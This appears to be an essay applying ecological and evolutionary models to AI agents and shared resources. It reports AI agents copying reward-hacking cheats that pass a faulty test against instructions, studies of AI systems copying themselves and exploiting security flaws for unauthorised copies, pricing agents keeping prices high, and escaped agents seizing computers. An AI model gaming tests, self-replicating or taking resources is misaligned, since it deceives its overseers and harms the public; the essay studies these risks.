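People and rival programs respond to an agent's success, and their response can undo it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which booking agents reserve extra restaurant tables to secure places for their users. The restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get a meal even though tables are empty. Each program does what its owner asked, but the booking system no longer works. In practice, curl's changing rules show a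 similar response to agents.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people buy. Agents of type A might work well with each other, while agents of type B might do well by exploiting type A. The following payoffs are an illustration.

| Agent | Earns when dealing with A | Earns when dealing with B |
|---|---|---|
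| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 |

If 80 per cent of agents are type A, an A earns 2.6 on average and a B earns 3.2, so buyers switch to B. If only 20 per cent are type A, an A earns 1.4 and a B earns 0.8, so buyers switch back. The market settles at half of each, where every agent earns 2. Every agent would earn 3 if all buyers chose A, but any single buyer could then gain by switching to B. A company that tested B in a market full of A would overestimate what B would earn once other buyers chose it too. The lower earnings also give people less reason to use agents at all.

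The feedback is positive if each type does best among its own kind. Whichever type starts out common enough then takes over, as happened with two of the bacteria that changed the acidity of their liquid. Pricing software may work this way. In simulations, separate pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. A program that avoids undercutting rivals is worth more to a seller if the rivals use it too. Sellers would then have reason to buy more such agents, and their customers would pay higher prices.

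Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Mutant machines that copy themselves faster than the others spread until machines make only machines and people have nothing left to consume. The machine population then sustains itself without serving anyone, but only because buyers cannot reliably tell the mutants from other machines and so keep paying for them.

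## Where the AI cases depart from the ecological models

Ecological models may apply to programs even though programs are not alive. Likavčan (2026), in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, argues that ecological concepts apply to any agents that change their surroundings and respond to the result, whatever the agents are made of. The paper is about the search for life on other planets, where nobody knows what form organisms or machines might take. It builds on niche construction, in which agents alter an environment that then affects later agents. The effect comes from the environment's structure, so it makes no difference whether a worm or a machine altered it. Agents can even coordinate without meeting by reading from and writing to a shared medium, which biologists call stigmergy. Ants do this with scent trails, and programs that edit the same code do something similar.

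This is a good reason to borrow ecology's vocabulary, but the results of the ecological models depend on their rules. To expect AI agents to improve their resources in the way that species do in the Tangled Nature model, we would have to accept five premises:

1. AI agents form a population whose size depends on a limiting resource.
2. The agents alter that resource.
3. Kinds of agent differ in their effect on the resource, and the differences last.
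4. Kinds that improve the resource last longer or spread further than kinds that damage it.
5. There are enough trials, with enough memory between them, for improvements to accumulate.

| Premise | Training data | Public knowledge sites | Computing power | Markets and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resource limits the number of agents | No, it affects their quality | No | Yes, in 2026 | Sometimes |
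| Agents alter it | Yes | Yes, mainly by replacing questions | Yes, but their own share is unclear | Yes |
| Kinds differ, and stay different | Partly | Partly | Yes, in computation per task | Partly |
| Kinds that improve it spread | Only if the data stay private | No, probably the reverse | Yes, for efficiency | Sometimes |
| Enough trials and memory | For private data, not for the web | No | Not yet | More than elsewhere |

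If a premise fails, the resource may still improve, but the ecological models give us no reason to expect it.

### Which resources limit the number of agents

Computing power is the only one of these resources that directly sets how many agents can run. If half of Stack Overflow disappeared, every running copy of every model would keep running. The loss might reduce the number of agents later, through worse models, fewer customers and less money for chips. But people make decisions at each of those steps, whereas a deer herd that loses half its grass shrinks without any human decision.

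People can also change what an agent needs, whereas deer cannot choose to do without grass. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers' time seemed to limit the coding agents, but the company then let more changes through without human review.

The agents alter all four resources, but mostly through people, who publish a model's text, stop posting questions or order more chips. A black daisy warms its patch regardless of what other organisms do, whereas a language model's effect on the web depends on whether its users publish its output unread or use it to correct an encyclopedia article. Since the same model can have opposite effects with different users, it is hard to sort models into those that improve the web and those that damage it.

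### What counts as an individual

Before asking whether differences between agents last, we have to decide what an individual agent is.

A running copy of a model is the closest thing to a single animal. It uses computing power and acts, and a company may run millions of copies at once. But these copies have identical weights and differ only in their instructions and context. A copy that finishes its task leaves behind only what it wrote or changed. It usually has no part in producing the next copy, which starts when a customer asks for it.

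A company can keep a set of weights and copy it exactly. Models differ in traits that affect a resource, such as how much computation they need for a task, and those differences last as long as companies run the models.

A product line such as Claude or GPT lasts for years, keeping many of its customers, training methods and data while the company replaces the model's weights. However, there are so few leading product lines that one company's luck could outweigh any general tendency.

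*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers a larger unit made up of people and AI. This unit would be a new individual in the evolutionary sense only if selection acted on the combination. A new way for people to store and pass on information would not be enough.

Whether a change counts as selection depends on what we count as an individual. Suppose 1,000 agents run on two models, half on each. An agent needs 10 units of computation on one model and 6 on the other, so the average is 8. If customers switch until 750 agents run on the more efficient model, the average falls to 7. In the Price equation, this is selection among models. If the company instead updates the less efficient model so that it needs 8 units, the average also falls to 7. This is not selection if we count product lines, because both are as common as before and one has simply changed,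 but it is selection if we count sets of weights, because a new set has replaced an old one.

I would not settle this by definition.

 What matters for the argument is whether an agent's effect on a resource carries over to the agents that follow it.

### How behaviour passes from one agent to another

Organisms mostly inherit their traits from their parents. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection needs only retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that retention does not require reproduction. Lenton accepts a similarly loose condition for selection in general, but contrasts it with the biologist Richard Lewontin's recipe for natural selection, in which offspring inherit fitness from their parents. AI systems easily meet the looser condition, by several routes:

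- Companies copy weights exactly, or train an existing model further, which usually preserves much of its behaviour.
- In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's output. The new model learns what the chosen examples show and may miss the rest.
- Models leave text on the web, in notes and in shared code, where rival companies' models can learn from it too.
- Developers imitate successful products and reuse designs, data and training environments. As Hendrycks points out, even a model trained from scratch therefore resembles its predecessors.

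A model trained on this year's web has many parents, because it has learned from the output of several companies' chatbots and from a lot of human writing. Lenton thinks researchers should use mathematics or measurement to decide whether a lineage with many parents has enough continuity for selection. For AI models, they would have to measure whether a model's successors affect a resource in the same way the model did.

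A behaviour can also spread between agents without reproduction or weight changes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model.

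Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Part of that gap may arise because agents cheat more on some problems than on others, so the experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence of copying.

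Cheats spread even when they were rejected. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. An organism that fails to reproduce leaves no offspring, but agents can still imitate rejected code if it stays where they can read it.

The behaviour did not last long, though. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 per cent against 32. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Model weights made a more lasting difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

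Shared text can spread a behaviour within minutes, but the behaviour may disappear when the text does. It could last longer if people kept the cheating code in a shared project or trained later models on it. Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting misbehaviour.

### Who decides which models continue

Developers decide which models to keep, and customers decide which to pay for. Baciak and colleagues suggest that a regulated bank may put trust and legal compliance first, while a start-up cares more about capability and price. Neither has much reason to choose a model for its effect on the public web.

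An agent that improves a resource may not benefit from the improvement. Suppose an agent finds a way to save a tenth of its company's computing power, and a month later the company replaces the agent with a better model. Copies of the new model then use the saved computing power. Cheats inside the company are not a problem here, because the company both pays for the improvement and benefits from it. But the improvement does nothing to preserve the kind of agent that made it.

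The important difference between these cases is how much the company benefits. It benefits from making its models cheaper to run or checking data for its own use, but much less from cleaning up the public web. In the case of question-and-answer sites, customers may choose the model that does more damage. If one chatbot answers 60 per cent of programmers' questions well enough that they never post them, and another answers 30 per cent, programmers will prefer the first, which keeps twice as many questions out of the public archive.

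Hendrycks expects competition to favour harmful agents more generally. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and companies and governments adopt whatever helps them beat their rivals. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful agents will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. On this view, an agent that depletes a shared resource without being noticed could replace one that spares it.

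Critics of Hendrycks's argument usually object that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as control over reproduction and notes that breeders have selected against dogs that attack people. *The Selfish Machine* also disputes the argument, but agrees that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

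The argument resumed in April 2026, when a team including the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The team distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and choose what to select, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry classes current AI development methods as breeding because people set the tests and control which versions continue.

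In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. Müller and colleagues also cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies.

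The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* calls for controls on replication and selection pressures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems but say regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

Boudry's description fits the four loops around deployed AI better. Companies choose which models to run, and the copying experiments show an ability to copy, not a self-sustaining population. But domestication does not protect a shared resource, since goats bred by people still overgraze. Breeders get the traits they select for, and a company that selects for revenue may get well-behaved agents that use up a public resource.

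Agents that escaped and copied themselves would fit the ecological models more closely. Their numbers would depend on the computers they could reach, and variants that reached more computers would spread. They could increase their supply of computers by taking them from everyone else.

### Trials and memory

A system can find stability by trial and error without getting steadily better at it. Lenton's example is the homeostat, a machine Ross Ashby built in the 1940s that kept changing its configuration until it found a stable one. In addition to trial and error, the entropic hierarchy needs memory and a reservoir of diversity.

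Lenton also describes "Dam world", an unpublished model by W. D. Hamilton and Peter Henderson. Members of an aquatic food web, added at random, could build or destroy a dam that set the size of their ecosystem. On average, the system became larger and more stable. We would need AI agents to do something close to this, but the resource they affected would have to last long enough for later arrivals to build on it.

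AI developers run many trials of models and keep the results in weights, code and published methods. The resources those models share go through far fewer trials. There is one public web and one Stack Overflow, and most AI companies depend on the same few makers of advanced chips. Selection among the parts could still change the whole, as with Earth's single biosphere. But the feedback loops around chatbots have run for only about four years, and the Tangled Nature model's upward trend is an average over many long histories.

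Software projects come closest to meeting this condition. There are many of them, each can set its own rules for AI contributions, and they can copy rules that work elsewhere. They also keep old versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change. The curl project tried out changes and kept track of the results when it ended its bounty, changed platforms and then made minor reports public.

These trials were a form of human learning. Learning can sometimes follow the same equation as selection, so this alone does not break the analogy. But the learner's goal also matters, and curl's maintainers want secure software and a bearable workload. They will keep rules that serve those goals even if the rules leave less work for agents.

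### Limits that people set in advance

Daisies respond to the temperature they experience, while people can respond to a forecast. In the simple model of a question-and-answer archive, most of the loss comes years after its cause, so somebody who calculated the loss in advance could act in time. Investment, licences and laws can make feedback happen earlier in this way. For example, voters can reject a data centre before it has used any electricity.

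Forecasts can also cause problems. If every company expects a chip shortage and orders more, they may create a glut. Trivedi and colleagues discuss predictions that affect their own outcomes, such as an election forecast that changes who turns out to vote. They also point out that developers can change a model in days, while new skills, routines and laws take weeks to years. People may therefore foresee a problem and still respond too late.

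Anthropic's decision to delay a training run in November 2026 reflects a kind of limit that none of the ecological models contains. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, in which Amodei says that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Growth in the logistic equation slows because the population is approaching its limit, whereas Anthropic slowed down because of what it thought might happen later.

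The effect was probably small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. Pretraining stops for six weeks, but progress continues because research does.

A repeated wait would cause a longer delay. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The forecasters estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes as law, they estimate delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures come from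 an uncertain model, and the forecasters favour a much longer slowdown.

They measure when new capabilities arrive, not how many agents can run. A training delay might temporarily increase the number that can run, if the company used the spare chips to run existing models.

Restraint may also spread among AI companies. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts recruits and its rivals copy it to compete for them. A company would then benefit itself by protecting something shared, as a daisy benefits from warming its own patch. The evidence is Amodei's own account of how rivals responded, and he accepts that commercial competition also discourages restraint.

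### Whose resource grows

In the Tangled Nature model, habitability (E) is the sum of species' effects on one another, so its value depends on which species we include. If we count only AI agents, E can be positive even when the agents' changes make conditions worse for people.

Suppose a region's power supply grows from 1,000 to 1,100 megawatts while the data centres running its AI agents increase their use from 100 to 300. Everybody else then has 800 megawatts instead of 900, even though the total supply has grown. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports a more extreme worry. AI and people already share energy, computing power and data, so an AI system that copied itself efficiently could eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

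Knowledge can shift in the same way, as when programmers' questions move from a public site to private chats. Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar scenario in medicine, in which radiologists come to rely on AI and lose some of their ability to read scans without it. They confirm the AI's suggestions, and those confirmations become training data for it. The AI is used more, and patients lose an independent check on its mistakes.

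People can also gain when a resource for agents shrinks. For example, curl's users benefit each time its maintainers fix a flaw that an agent has found, which leaves fewer flaws for agents to find.
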